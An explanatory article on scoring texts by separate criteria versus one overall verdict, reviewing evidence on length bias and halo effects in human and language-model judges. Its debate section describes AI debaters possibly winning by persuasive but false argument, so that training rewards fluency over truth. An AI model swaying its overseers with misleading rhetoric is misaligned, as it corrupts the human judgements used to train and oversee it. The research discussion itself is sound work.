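# Scoring arguments by separate criteria or by one overall verdict

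## What is the difference between scoring by criteria and giving an overall verdict?

In analytic scoring, a judge rates a text on several stated criteria, such as accuracy, organisation and use of evidence, and gives each criterion its own score. With a holistic verdict, the judge gives one overall judgement of a text, or decides which text is better, without separate scores. Both methods are common among teachers who mark essays, judges at debating competitions and researchers who compare AI systems. The choice matters because length, fluency and a confident tone can sway judges, and it is not obvious whether separate criteria reduce that influence.

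### Basic terms

Both methods have long been used to test writing. Carr, in *A Comparison of the Effects of Analytic and Holistic Rating Scale Types* (2000), describes a holistic scale as one number for a whole composition and an analytic scale as several subscales, which may or may not be added into a total. One overall mark is quicker and cheaper, and examiners need less training. Separate marks take longer but can show that a writer is strong in some skills and weak in others. Carr cites a set of 100 essays by advanced students of English in which ratings of organisation and coherence had almost no correlation with grammatical accuracy (.083), so two students with the same overall mark could need different help. Critics of analytic scoring object that there is no agreement on which separable skills, if any, make up good writing.

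Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012), in *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, describe a weakness of each method. Raters who give one overall mark may disagree because they weight an essay's qualities differently. Scoring by separate criteria is open to the halo effect, in which a single impression may influence every mark.

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with a description of each score level and a weight for each criterion. A checklist is a rubric whose items the judge answers yes or no. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference as deciding "whether" versus "how much".

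Scoring is analytic when each criterion gets its own mark, but a rubric with several criteria can also be used to give one overall mark. Lai and colleagues gave one group of raters a rubric that covered four traits of an essay (development of ideas, organisation, voice and conventions) and had them award a single mark from 0 to 3. Another group scored analytically, awarding a separate mark for each of the same four traits. Similarly, a language model prompt in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) lists correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and robustness to style, then instructs the model to judge "holistically" and return one verdict.

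The judge in that case is an LLM judge, a large language model prompted or trained to score or compare texts. A large language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Researchers use LLM judges because these models can grade far more material than people can.

Rhetorical sway is a change in judgement caused by presentation while the content stays the same. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) defines it formally. Let R(y | x, p) be the judge's evaluation of an answer y to a prompt x on a criterion p. Let y′ be the same answer rewritten to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with its quality on p unchanged, so that p(y′) = p(y). The presentation has distracted the judge if R(y′ | x, p) ≠ R(y | x, p). A comparison can show sway only if it holds content and quality fixed, because a longer answer often contains more and a judge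 may be right to prefer it.

### Two separate choices

Anyone who designs a judging procedure has to decide between criteria and an overall judgement. They also have to decide whether the judge scores each text alone or compares two texts directly. Discussions of "rubrics versus preferences" tend to merge these decisions, but they combine freely:

| | Each text alone | Two texts side by side |
|---|---|---|
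| **Separate criteria** | A score on each criterion for each text | For each criterion, which text does better |
| **Overall judgement** | One mark for each text | Which text is better |

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) gives an example of each entry in the left-hand column. Language models gave each essay in the ASAP 2.0 collection one overall mark and rated each essay in the ELLIPSE collection on six dimensions. For criteria with direct comparison, *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes a model that compares two answers on one criterion at a time, with a weighted average of those verdicts giving the preference. For an overall judgement with direct comparison, Yang, Chen and colleagues had practising lawyers read two pieces of legal work and pick the better one in *JudgmentBench* (2026).

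The two choices are independent in practice as well as in principle. Chen, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Structured Rubrics*, built a judging system that applies the same set of criteria whether it is given one answer or two. It scores a single answer from 1 to 5. With two answers, it judges both on every criterion, computes a final score for each and compares the scores.

Scoring by criteria records more information than an overall verdict. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that criterion scores for two answers always yield a preference, since the higher total wins and equal totals tie. The scores can't be recovered from the preference alone. Suppose a rubric has one criterion for a correct final answer and another for supporting reasoning. If the judge records only which answer it prefers, a reader can't tell which of the two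 criteria that answer met.

Confusing the choice between criteria and an overall verdict with the choice between judging texts alone and comparing them can lead to wrong conclusions about experiments. Yang and colleagues used a language model to write legal work at three intended levels of quality. For some tasks, lawyers scored each piece alone against a detailed rubric; for others, they compared two pieces and gave an overall preference. They preferred the piece of higher intended quality 66.9 per cent of the time, while the rubric scores favoured it 54.2 per cent of the time. Both choices changed at once, so the difference may not be due to overall judgement. The lawyers may have done better because they had two texts to compare, a possibility that Yang and colleagues consider. The pieces of higher intended quality were also usually longer. After a follow-up in which the weaker piece was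 sometimes longer, the researchers estimated that about two thirds of the preferences' advantage over chance was associated with length. They caution that length may be part of quality in legal work.

Tripathi and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of comparison. They took pairs of answers from a set of open-ended conversations and rewrote the one a model judge ranked lower in an assertive, wordy or flattering style. The rewrite reversed the judge's preference in about 35 per cent of cases when the judge compared the two answers directly, and in about 9 per cent when it scored each answer alone. The judges were four openly available models that newer ones have since overtaken, and a mark out of seven may be too coarse to show a small effect. Still, the gap suggests that direct comparison can make a judge easier to sway, whether or not it uses criteria.

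Comparing answers may matter less when the grader has a rubric, at least for accuracy. *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model on answers to law-school exams. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal writing, reports that when the model used the rubric, it agreed with the professors no better by comparing answers in pairs than by grading them one at a time. This result concerns agreement with the professors, so it doesn't show how much style influenced the model or the professors.

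### AI safety via debate

The choice of method is particularly important in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposes a way for people to train AI systems by judging their outputs even when those outputs are too complicated to judge directly. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each system is trained to win, and one side's win is the other's loss. The paper's central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If one debater recommends a holiday in Bali, the other can point out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the first can reply that an express service takes two weeks. The judge then only has to decide whether the passport can arrive in time, rather than weigh every consideration about holidays.

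Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a theorem and a small experiment. The theorem replaces the human judge with an algorithm of limited power. It shows that, with perfect play on both sides, the algorithm could settle a far larger class of problems by judging a debate (the complexity class PSPACE) than by checking a single answer (NP). In the experiment, two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier. With six pixels revealed, the classifier was 59.4 per cent accurate when the pixels were random and 88.9 per cent accurate when the debaters chose them. Neither result involves prose, so neither could show what happens when a judge likes a confident tone. Irving and colleagues treated the reliability of human judges as an open empirical question, and hoped that debaters would convince them by revealing subtle points and not by "misleading salesmanship".

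A judge's taste matters more in AI debate than in an ordinary exam because the verdict is also the training signal. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) explains that a human who approves an answer is allocating reward to the system that produced it. If judges too often prefer fluent false answers to plainly worded true ones, training will reinforce fluency and make later debaters more fluent. Irving and colleagues suggested instructing the judge to pick the agent who said "the most useful true thing", which requires comparing the two sides directly and giving an overall verdict. Scoring by separate criteria would therefore change the original design.

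*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports gains from debate for human judges and mixed results for weaker models as judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetorical devices shifted human verdicts towards the side that used them.

### An example: the speed limit

Suppose that a town lowers the speed limit on all its streets from 50 to 30 km/h in January, and that its road injuries fall by 20 per cent over the year. In similar neighbouring towns, which keep the old limit, injuries also fall by 20 per cent. Two debaters must say whether the lower limit caused the town's fall in injuries. One gives a short answer:

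> Injuries fell just as much in similar towns that kept the old limit, so the figures give no reason to think the new limit caused the fall in this town.

The other gives a long answer:

> Yes, and the evidence leaves no room for doubt. A car travelling at 30 km/h needs far less road to stop than one travelling at 50, and is far less likely to kill a pedestrian in a collision. The town therefore applied the lower limit to all its streets, and within a year road injuries fell by 20 per cent. Neighbouring towns also had a good year, which is welcome news for the region. In this town, however, the order of events is decisive. Injuries fell after the limit was lowered, so the lower limit caused the fall.

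The facts in the long answer are correct, but it wrongly infers "because of" from "after". This fallacy, *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, is one of seven that Liu and colleagues selected for their debates. It defeats the argument because nothing else in the answer is enough to establish the conclusion. The physics of braking shows only that a lower limit can reduce injuries, not that it did so here. The neighbours' figures are evidence against that conclusion, but the answer mentions them without drawing any consequence from them.

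Since the two answers differ in content as well as style, a judge who prefers the long one may have missed the error for reasons unrelated to style. To measure the effect of style, a researcher would rewrite the long answer in flat, tentative language, keep every claim and the faulty step, and see whether its score dropped. The original pair poses a harder practical problem, which is whether good presentation can outweigh a defect that should decide the matter. Tripathi and colleagues built similar pairs, comparing a plain answer that followed three formatting instructions with assertive answers that broke one, two or all of them.

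### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that separate criteria make judges pay attention to content. A judge giving an overall verdict can favour a long answer because it feels thorough, without ever examining its last step, whereas a judge who must score the soundness of the inference has to find it first. Separate scores may also let a polished text gain marks for clarity without gaining any for reasoning. Yang and colleagues' own results favoured overall preferences, but they list several strengths of rubrics, including that they limit a rater's discretion to dimensions fixed in advance and document the basis for each score. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have proposed checklists and explicit decision criteria, among other remedies, for bias in human judgement.

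The rival hypothesis is that the same impression still affects the result, but in a different way. A judge who admires the prose may also score the reasoning generously. If organisation, completeness and style together carry more weight than reasoning, a fluent text can win despite a low score for reasoning. The choice of criteria may also be biased. Someone who values thorough writing may write a rubric that includes thoroughness and leaves out validity, and a judge who applies it faithfully will reproduce that preference.

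A detailed list of criteria does not guarantee that a judge will focus on the most serious defect. In a Polish study described in Nagl's review, a language model received an examination committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, then gave three machine-written judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. The comparison did not isolate style, so it does not show that the writing style swayed the model.

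The hypotheses predict different results for plain and polished versions of a text with the same content. If separate criteria remove sway, the gap between the versions should shrink in the final result, whether that is a total or a choice of winner. If criteria only move sway from one score to another, the gap should persist in the final result even where the reasoning score stays the same. Each hypothesis may be right about part of a rubric. For example, polish might not affect the reasoning score, while longer texts still score higher for development.

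## Why do longer essays score higher, and do separate criteria prevent it?

Markers tend to give longer essays higher scores, and researchers have measured this tendency since at least the 1970s. They usually report it as a correlation, which is 0 when scores show no tendency to rise or fall with length and 1 when scores rise with length in a perfect straight line. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, cite a review in which most studies found correlations between .50 and .70. Squaring those correlations gives the share of the variation in scores that length can predict, which is between a quarter and a half.

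### How strong the link is

An early study by Nold and Freedman (1977) measured how well features of an essay predict its overall mark, using timed essays by 22 first-year students at Stanford University. *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985* (Haswell and Elliot, 2019) reports that word count predicted 20 per cent of the variation in marks, and that no other feature of the text added more than 4 percentage points. *Factors Influencing Teachers' Quality Judgments of Students' Written Work* (Turanli, 2010) credits Grobe (1981) and Breland and Jones (1984) with also finding that length predicts holistic scores.

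An earlier report by Breland and Jones (1982), *Perceptions of Writing Skills*, suggests one reason why longer essays score higher. They drew 806 essays at random from more than 80,000 written for an admissions test of the College Board, the American organisation behind the SAT. Readers rated 20 characteristics of each essay, and the researchers tested which ratings best predicted the overall mark from the original reading. Organisation, transitions, supporting evidence and originality of ideas were the strongest predictors, while punctuation, pronouns and subject–verb agreement were weaker. Evidence and transitions take words, so length could predict the mark even if readers never considered it.

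The SAT gained a 25-minute essay in 2005, and newspapers soon reported complaints that it rewarded length. Perelman, a critic with 25 years of grading experience, said that anyone who graded the essays by length without reading them would be "right over 90 percent of the time". He based this on a small set of essays used to train raters. Kobrin, Deng and Shaw (2007), in *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, checked the claim with 2,820 essays from the first three sittings. The correlation between word count and score was .62 overall and ranged from .57 to .68 across six essay questions. Length therefore predicted 39 per cent of the variation in scores, a large share but well short of Perelman's claim. One short essay, of 220 words, still received 11 points out of 12.

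Kobrin and colleagues also recorded whether each handwritten essay reached a second page. Those that did averaged 7.4 points, and the rest averaged 5.3. Adjusted for word count, the averages were 7.2 and 6.5. Spreading the same number of words over more paper adds no argument, so the remaining gap may mean that readers were influenced by how long an essay looked. The gap may also come from imprecise word counts. Two people counting the words in the same essay came within two words of each other only 77 per cent of the time, and with such errors the adjustment doesn't fully remove the effect of actual length.

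### A fair sign or a bias

The link has two main explanations, which Fleckenstein and colleagues call the "appropriate heuristic" and "judgment bias" assumptions. Under the first, longer essays are better on average, so markers are right to treat length as evidence of quality. Under the second, markers give longer essays more credit than their quality deserves.

Kobrin and colleagues, who worked for the College Board, argue that the link between length and score is fair because a writer needs a certain length to develop a point of view, and readers of the SAT essay properly take development into account. In a short timed exam, length may also reflect fluency. This argument is stronger for people writing in a foreign language, since searching for words leaves them less attention for content and organisation. It is weaker for other kinds of writing. Fleckenstein and colleagues give the example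 of an email, which readers expect to be concise. But Perelman argued in the Los Angeles Times article *New SAT* (2005) that the test would encourage students to equate quantity with quality.

A correlation between length and score cannot show which of these explanations is correct. The short answer in the speed-limit example relies on a comparison with similar towns. One writer might lengthen it by giving the figures for each town and explaining why the towns are comparable, while another might make the same point three times. A marker who rewards evidence would raise the mark only for the first version, but a marker who rewards length would raise it for both. If most of the long essays are long because they contain more evidence, both markers' scores will correlate strongly with length.

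Adjusting for the writers' ability narrows the possible explanations a little. Fleckenstein and colleagues analysed 2,389 essays by students in their eleventh year of school in Germany and Switzerland. The students had 30 minutes to discuss whether a teacher's ability to relate to students matters more than knowledge of the subject. Professional raters gave each essay an overall mark from 0 to 5. The researchers combined each student's English grade, reading and listening results, and confidence in writing English into one measure of proficiency. More proficient students wrote longer essays, but the correlation was only .36. Proficiency and background variables such as gender and cognitive ability explained 38 per cent of the variation in marks. Adding length raised this to 62 per cent.

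They suggest that the extra 24 percentage points could be a sign of bias, because length affected the marks much more than its link with proficiency would explain. However, two students with equally good English can differ in how well they build an argument, and tests of reading and listening do not measure that skill, nor does a question about confidence. Some of the 24 points may therefore be fair credit for better-developed essays.

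### An experiment on text length

The same researchers then ran an experiment with essays chosen so that length was unrelated to quality, as measured by the professional marks. They selected 45 essays on which both professional raters had agreed, five for each combination of three marks (2, 3 and 4) and three lengths (up to 261 words, 262 to 318, and 319 or more). The judges were 84 trainee teachers at a university in northern Germany with no experience of rating such essays. Each read nine essays, one of each combination, and gave each essay an overall mark using the professionals' rubric.

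If the trainees had rewarded length, their marks would have risen from left to right in this table of averages:

| Professional mark | Short essays | Medium essays | Long essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |

Overall, the average mark fell as essays got longer, from 3.11 for short essays to 2.78 for medium and 2.70 for long ones. The difference was statistically significant and came mainly from the weakest essays. For essays with a professional mark of 3, length made no significant difference.

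Fleckenstein and colleagues conclude that length biases judgement, and that the direction of the bias depends on who is marking and in what setting. They suggest that the trainees saw foreign-language writing mainly as avoiding mistakes, and longer texts usually contain more of them. The trainees may also have underestimated how hard it is to write at length in 30 minutes, since comparable school exams in Germany usually allow closer to 90.

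Fleckenstein and colleagues discuss another possible explanation for the result. Essays counted as equal in quality if professionals had given them the same mark, and those marks may already have included a reward for length. Suppose professionals add half a point to long essays. A long essay they marked 3 then deserves 2.5, while a short essay they marked 3 deserves 3. A trainee who ignored length would give the long essay the lower mark and would seem to be penalising length. The researchers think it implausible that beginners are less biased than trained experts, and prefer to treat the professionals' reward for length as partly justified. But expertise is weak evidence of less bias here. In two comparisons mentioned in their review, the correlation between length and score was slightly stronger among experienced raters than among novices. The researchers also note that the professionals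 had been trained to value length in this type of essay.

Kobrin and colleagues proposed a cleaner test, using essays on the same topic that give the same examples and differ only in length. Turanli asked 48 teachers to mark two essays in instalments. The average mark for the simpler essay rose from 60.3 out of 100 at the halfway point to 64.5 at the end. The average for the more advanced essay rose from 71.2 to 73.0, which may have been chance. The second half of each essay added content as well as words, so the experiment did not isolate length. About half of the teachers gave one overall mark and the others scored three criteria, but Turanli tested the effect of length on all the teachers together, so the experiment cannot show whether separate criteria reduced that effect.

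An experiment by Freedman (1979), which Haswell and Elliot describe, shows that markers who give one overall mark respond to content. Freedman had students rewrite 32 papers to be strong or weak in particular respects, and teachers then marked them on a four-point scale. Papers with strong content scored 1.06 points higher than papers with weak content, while strong mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation) added about half a point. Freedman was not testing length, and the papers with strong content may have been longer. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that overall marks reflect little more than length.

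### Six criteria and an overall mark

The fullest evidence on whether separate criteria screen out length comes from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation that runs TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers applying to universities. Lee, Gentile and Kantor (2008), in *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL® CBT Essays*, studied 930 essays from the computer-based version of the test, each by a different candidate. Half discussed whether history and literature are more important to study than science and mathematics, and the other half discussed children who spend a lot of time practising sports.

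Each essay already had an overall mark from 1 to 6, the average of two readers' scores. The researchers recruited teachers of English as a second language and trained TOEFL raters to score the essays again on six criteria: development, organisation, vocabulary, sentence variety, grammar and usage, and mechanics. Each criterion score was the average of two ratings. A program called e-rater also measured 12 features of each text, including word count.

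The six criterion scores correlated strongly with one another (.66 to .89) and with the overall mark (.72 to .90). A single rater's general impression cannot fully explain this, because for 400 of the 465 essays on each topic, one group of raters scored development and organisation while a different group scored the other four criteria.

All the scores also rose with the number of words, so Lee and colleagues calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two scores are related after subtracting from each the part that a third quantity, here length, can predict. They used both the number of words and its square, so that an extra hundred words could count for more in a short essay than in a long one. The table gives the results for the two topics, with history and science first and sports second.

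| Criterion | Correlation with length | Correlation with overall mark | The same, with length controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | .88, .88 | .88, .88 | .35, .35 |
| Organisation | .80, .80 | .85, .83 | .35, .24 |
| Vocabulary | .84, .82 | .90, .88 | .50, .44 |
| Sentence variety | .79, .80 | .87, .87 | .49, .48 |
| Grammar and usage | .75, .74 | .83, .85 | .47, .55 |
| Mechanics | .60, .67 | .72, .75 | .40, .28 |

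The correlations among the criteria also fell. Most were between .15 and .50 after the adjustment, and only sentence variety and grammar remained closely related, at .67 and .69. Lee and colleagues conclude that the high correlations between overall and criterion scores were "largely attributable to the impact of essay length" on both.

Among the criteria, development scores correlated most strongly with essay length and mechanics scores least. The overall mark correlated with length slightly more strongly than any criterion did, at .89 and .90. Separate criteria did not confine the influence of length to development, the one score where it might belong. Vocabulary and organisation scores followed length almost as closely as development did, but they should have risen much less if raters had credited length only as a sign of developed ideas.

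Adding up the criteria would not have removed the link with length either. Based on the published correlations, if an examiner put the six scores on a common scale and weighted them equally, the total would have a correlation with length of about .86 on one topic and .87 on the other, only a little below the figures for the overall mark. In a smaller study of primary school pupils, which Fleckenstein and colleagues cite, the overall mark and a separate score for content each had a correlation of .62 with length.

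### How far the ETS figures can be trusted

The study's design made its correlations higher than they would be in an ordinary batch of essays. The researchers deliberately included many very good and very bad essays, and a wide range of quality tends to strengthen correlations. They also told the raters to give any essay of less than about 90 words the lowest score on every criterion, because it offers too little to judge. That rule tied all six criteria to length at the bottom of the scale. It did not apply to the overall marks, which came from the original test, so without it the criteria might have compared more favourably with those marks.

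Partial correlation is also limited as a test of fairness, because developing an idea takes words, and subtracting the effect of length subtracts some genuine development too. The fall from .88 to .35 for development therefore does not show that raters were rewarding length itself. The high correlations for vocabulary and grammar do not prove bias either, since candidates with better English may write more and also write better. The study found a strong link between criterion scores and length, but it did not compare long and short versions of the same content, so it cannot show how much of that link came from length itself influencing raters.

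The e-rater measurements give some idea of what the raters were responding to apart from length. One measurement, which compared an essay's words with those in top-scoring essays on the same question, had a correlation of .71 with the development score, but only .02 once length was controlled. Accuracy in mechanics, based on the rate of errors the program detected, had a correlation of .59 with the raters' mechanics score, and .43 after controlling for length. The mechanics scores therefore reflected something other than length that the program could measure. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that none of the 12 measurements captured depth of development, so raters may have recognised good development that the program could not detect.

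### Where separate scores helped

Separate scoring distinguished mechanics better than any other criterion. Between 11 and 13 per cent of the essays on each topic had uneven scores, often because of mechanics. One group of 14 essays on history and science, averaging 371 words, had average marks of 5.2 out of 6 overall and 5.3 for development, but only 2.6 out of 5 for mechanics. A group of 18 short essays on the same topic, averaging 131 words, had the opposite pattern, with averages of 3.9 for mechanics but only 2.8 overall. Someone who saw only the overall marks would not have known that the long essays were careless or that the short ones were comparatively accurate. In the study of primary school pupils, the score for grammar and spelling had almost no correlation with length (.09).

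These results suggest that length affects scores on a criterion less when raters can check it against particular words and sentences, as they can with spelling. Whether a writer has developed an idea "enough" is harder to judge, and the amount of text is an obvious clue. In the speed-limit example, a score for development could therefore favour the long answer despite its faulty step. None of the six ETS criteria measured reasoning separately, so the study does not show how closely a score for reasoning would follow length.

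To reduce the effect of length, Lee and colleagues mainly suggested controlling how long the essays are, for example with a strict length requirement. They thought this might also make the criterion scores more distinct. Fleckenstein and colleagues mention a proposal to train raters on examples that vary in length at every score level, so that they see good short essays and poor long ones. Either measure could be used as easily with an overall mark as with a set of criteria.

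## Do raters judge each criterion on its own?

The halo effect limits how well separate criteria can keep rhetoric from swaying a judgement. It occurs when one impression of a text influences scores that should be independent of it. If a rater gives the reasoning a higher score because they admire the prose, the scoresheet will make the influence of the prose look like a judgement of content.

### True and illusory halo

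People who organise an essay well often argue well too, and a fair judge will give them high marks for both. Eckes and Jin (2022) distinguish this "true" halo, which comes from a real link between the qualities, from "illusory" halo, which the rater adds. The correlation between two sets of scores usually reflects both kinds of halo, so the closely related criterion scores in the ETS study did not prove illusory halo.

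The long answer in the speed-limit example is orderly and clear, so a judge may be right to give it high marks for organisation and clarity. Also giving it a high mark for reasoning because it reads well would be illusory halo.

Halo and rhetorical sway overlap, but each can occur without the other. An examiner who admires a brilliant argument may overlook its spelling mistakes, which is halo without sway from presentation. A confident tone may raise the score for reasoning without first affecting any other score, which is sway without halo. Most studies of halo examine correlations between scores, so they do not measure sway directly.

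Those correlations are hard to compare across studies. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) complained that researchers defined and calculated "halo" in different ways.

### One trait or all four

One way to estimate the true correlation is to have each rater score only one criterion. The raters in the ETS study each scored at least two, but Lai and colleagues did this in the study that compared analytic scores with a single mark. They had four groups that each scored a single trait, as well as the group that scored all four traits and the group that gave one overall mark. Each group had 40 raters, who worked at scoring centres run by the education company Pearson. Two raters from every group read each of 2,000 explanatory essays on a question for seventh-grade pupils, and the researchers added the two scores together.

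The table shows how closely the traits were related when different people scored them and when the same people scored all four.

| Pair of traits | Different raters for each trait | Same raters for all traits |
|---|---|---|
| Development and organisation | .56 | .73 |
| Development and voice | .59 | .71 |
| Organisation and voice | .63 | .75 |
| Development and conventions | .42 | .55 |
| Organisation and conventions | .52 | .65 |
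| Voice and conventions | .50 | .62 |

Every correlation was higher when the same people scored all the traits. Lai and colleagues estimate that halo may account for 16 to 24 per cent of the correlations in the right-hand column. The estimate could be too high because some raters are harsher than others. If a harsh pair marks an essay down on all four traits, the traits will look more closely related even if neither rater formed a general impression of the essay. The researchers also did not assign raters to groups at random. The groups differed in age, although their members agreed with each other at similar rates.

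The estimate could also be too low. A person who scores only organisation still reads the whole essay, and may score organisation higher because the sentences are elegant. If elegant sentences also raise the development scores other people give, the two traits will be correlated even with different raters, and that correlation will be mistaken for a true one.

The researchers' statistical model gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. It divided the variation in scores into a part due to each trait, a part due to the scoring method and random error. The scores of the raters who judged all four traits had a large common part that the traits didn't explain, as halo would predict. But the scores of the single-trait raters had one too, even though none of them could have carried an impression from one trait's score to another's. The two common parts correlated at .91. Lai and colleagues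 found the result odd and called for research on whether other aspects of the writing affect people who score only one trait. The common part may also reflect real differences in quality, since some essays are better than others in most respects.

They then used only the single-trait scores and the overall marks to test how many different qualities the scores measured. They could distinguish at most two: conventions (such as spelling and grammar) and everything else. After allowing for random error, the estimated correlation between these two was .85, and between organisation and voice it was .99. The statistical tests did not all favour the same number of qualities, but the researchers reached the same conclusion in the journal version of the study, *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores* (Lai, Wolfe and Vickers, 2015).

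For these essays, then, the four scores on a scoresheet reflected about two distinct judgements. Halo between scores cannot fully explain this, because the researchers had excluded the raters who scored several traits. Pupils who organise their work well may also tend to write with a strong voice. Other texts can have one quality without another. The long speed-limit answer, for example, is well organised but unsound. A judge who has learned from ordinary essays that good organisation and good reasoning go together would be wrong about that answer.

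### Spelling errors and the score for argument

Researchers have known since the 1960s that surface errors can lower marks for content. *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!* (Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues, 2021) reviews two early experiments in which teachers and students marked versions of a history essay that differed only in spelling, punctuation and grammar. They were told to judge only the content, but they gave lower marks to versions with more than three spelling errors per 100 words. A later experiment found the same tendency. Asking raters for a single score on one criterion therefore did not stop presentation from affecting that score.

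Jansen and colleagues ran a similar test with several criteria. They took four English essays by secondary-school students learning the language, two strong and two weak, and made two versions of each, one with one spelling or punctuation error per 100 words and the other with seven. The two versions were otherwise identical, and all the essays had between 450 and 465 words. Fifty-one trainee teachers at universities in Kiel and Basel each read four essays, gave each an overall mark on a six-level scale, and then scored it on seven four-level scales.

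| Scale | Average with few errors | Average with many errors |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mark (six levels) | 3.99 | 3.32 |
| Spelling and punctuation | 3.18 | 1.78 |
| Grammar | 2.82 | 2.24 |
| Vocabulary | 2.74 | 2.31 |
| Organisation of paragraphs | 2.78 | 2.46 |
| Overall task completion | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| Support of arguments | 2.84 | 2.64 |
| Introduction and conclusion | 2.72 | 2.55 |

The spelling errors lowered the score for spelling, as they should have, but they also lowered the scores for grammar, vocabulary, organisation of paragraphs, task completion and support of arguments. The score for introduction and conclusion fell too, but that may have been chance. Jansen and colleagues suggest that judges could score this criterion by looking at only two parts of the text, and so found it easier to ignore the spelling elsewhere. However, when the researchers repeated the experiment with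 other trainees, the errors did lower that score.

Not all of these effects are clear cases of halo. One of the inserted errors was a missing full stop that ran two sentences together, which a reasonable judge might count against grammar. A misspelt word might also suggest a weak vocabulary. The effects on ratings of arguments and paragraphs are harder to justify, because the errors did not change the evidence or its order.

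Scoring by separate criteria limited the effect of the errors to some extent. The score for support of arguments fell by 0.20, or 7 per cent of its range, about half the 13 per cent fall in the overall mark. But the average of all seven criteria fell by 0.48, or 16 per cent of its range. An examiner who averaged the criteria would have penalised the errors at least as heavily as the trainees did in their overall marks, because the same mistakes lowered the scores on several criteria.

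The trainees gave their overall mark before scoring the criteria, which may have encouraged them to base the criterion scores on a general impression. A group that scored the criteria first, or gave no overall mark, might have shown a weaker halo effect.

In the repeat experiment, Jansen and colleagues gave 30 trainees a one-sentence warning that spelling errors strongly influence teachers' assessments. Another 36 received only an instruction to judge in a balanced and fair way. The warning reduced the effect of spelling on three of the six scales that should have been independent of it, namely support of arguments, vocabulary and task completion. The reduction was largest for support of arguments, at 0.80 standard deviations. The researchers found no reliable reduction for paragraphs, grammar, or introduction and conclusion.

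A simple instruction can therefore weaken the halo effect without removing it. This warning named the feature that was distorting the scores, while the general appeal to fairness did not. Protecting a judge against the influence of confident tone or length would likewise require knowing in advance that these were likely to sway the judge. A judge giving one overall verdict could receive the same warning, so its success is not a reason to prefer separate criteria.

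### The order of the criteria

If one score influences the next, the order of the criteria might matter. One experiment tested this with 11 newly trained Korean raters, who scored 30 essays about smoking in restaurants for content, organisation, vocabulary and language use. Each rater scored the essays three times, at least a week apart, using the usual order, the reverse order and a random order. The screen showed one criterion at a time, and raters could not go back to change a score.

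None of the three orders produced a large group-wide halo effect, but the random order produced slightly less than the other two. The usual and reverse orders both put content next to organisation and vocabulary next to language use. Scoring similar criteria in succession may have led raters to treat them as more alike than they were. Two of the 11 raters showed signs of halo in all three sessions, so random order did not help everyone.

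This is weak evidence that halo was small. The group measure depended on whether the average scores for the four criteria differed, on the theory that halo makes them converge. But a rater who made only one judgement per essay could still produce different averages by always scoring language use one point below content. There were also few raters, and the differences between criteria never exceeded half a point on a seven-point scale.

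Assessors can keep the scores more separate by scoring every text on one criterion before starting the next. *The development and psychometric properties of a measure*, a paper on applications to a master's course in occupational therapy, cites research in which this method produced less halo than scoring one whole application at a time. By the time assessors return to an application, they have read many others and may not remember how they scored it.

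### Language models as raters

An LLM judge can score each criterion without seeing its other scores if each criterion gets a separate call that includes the text. When a single call covers the whole rubric, the judge writes all the scores in one reply, so each score can depend on those before it.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested whether separate calls reduce halo, using 12 language models and 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English. The judges scored the Portuguese essays on five skills from the rubric of ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Sunkavalli estimated the expected score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the criterion, then measured how much the remaining errors on different criteria rose and fell together. This "residual halo" would be about 0 if a judge's errors on one criterion were unrelated to those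 on another.

When the judges scored all five skills in one call, residual halo averaged .26 and ranged from .15 to .49. Sunkavalli then had the six cheapest judges rescore 125 of the essays, with a separate call for each skill. Residual halo fell for five of the six, and the median fell from .31 to .16.

Sunkavalli describes this test as exploratory because he added it after registering the plan for the main study. It used a small set of essays and none of the more expensive judges. The judges had to reply in no more than 100 tokens (short pieces of text), so they could not write out their reasons before scoring. Doing so might have changed the amount of halo. Separate calls made the scores less alike, but the test does not show that they made any score less sensitive to style, because the essays did not come in plain and polished versions.

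The remaining .16 may have an explanation similar to the one for Lai and colleagues' single-trait raters. In a separate call, the judge can't see the other scores but still reads the whole text, so fluent prose can influence each of the five scores. Some of the remainder may instead be true correlation that the statistical model failed to remove.

It is unclear whether language models show more halo than people. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that they might, but it set the models' scores for Portuguese essays against human scores for English ones. When he had the models score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, the result reversed:

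| Set of English essays | Median for the language models | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | .19 | .36 and .47 |
| Set 8 | .37 | .53 and .59 |

Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether the models have less halo until someone repeats the comparison with a preregistered plan. He ran the second comparison only after seeing the result of the first. The same human raters also had values between .00 and .26 in the planned comparison and between .36 and .59 in the second, because he had estimated the expected scores differently. The test of separate calls is less exposed to this problem, since it compared the same judges on the same essays.

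### Do separate calls make scores more accurate?

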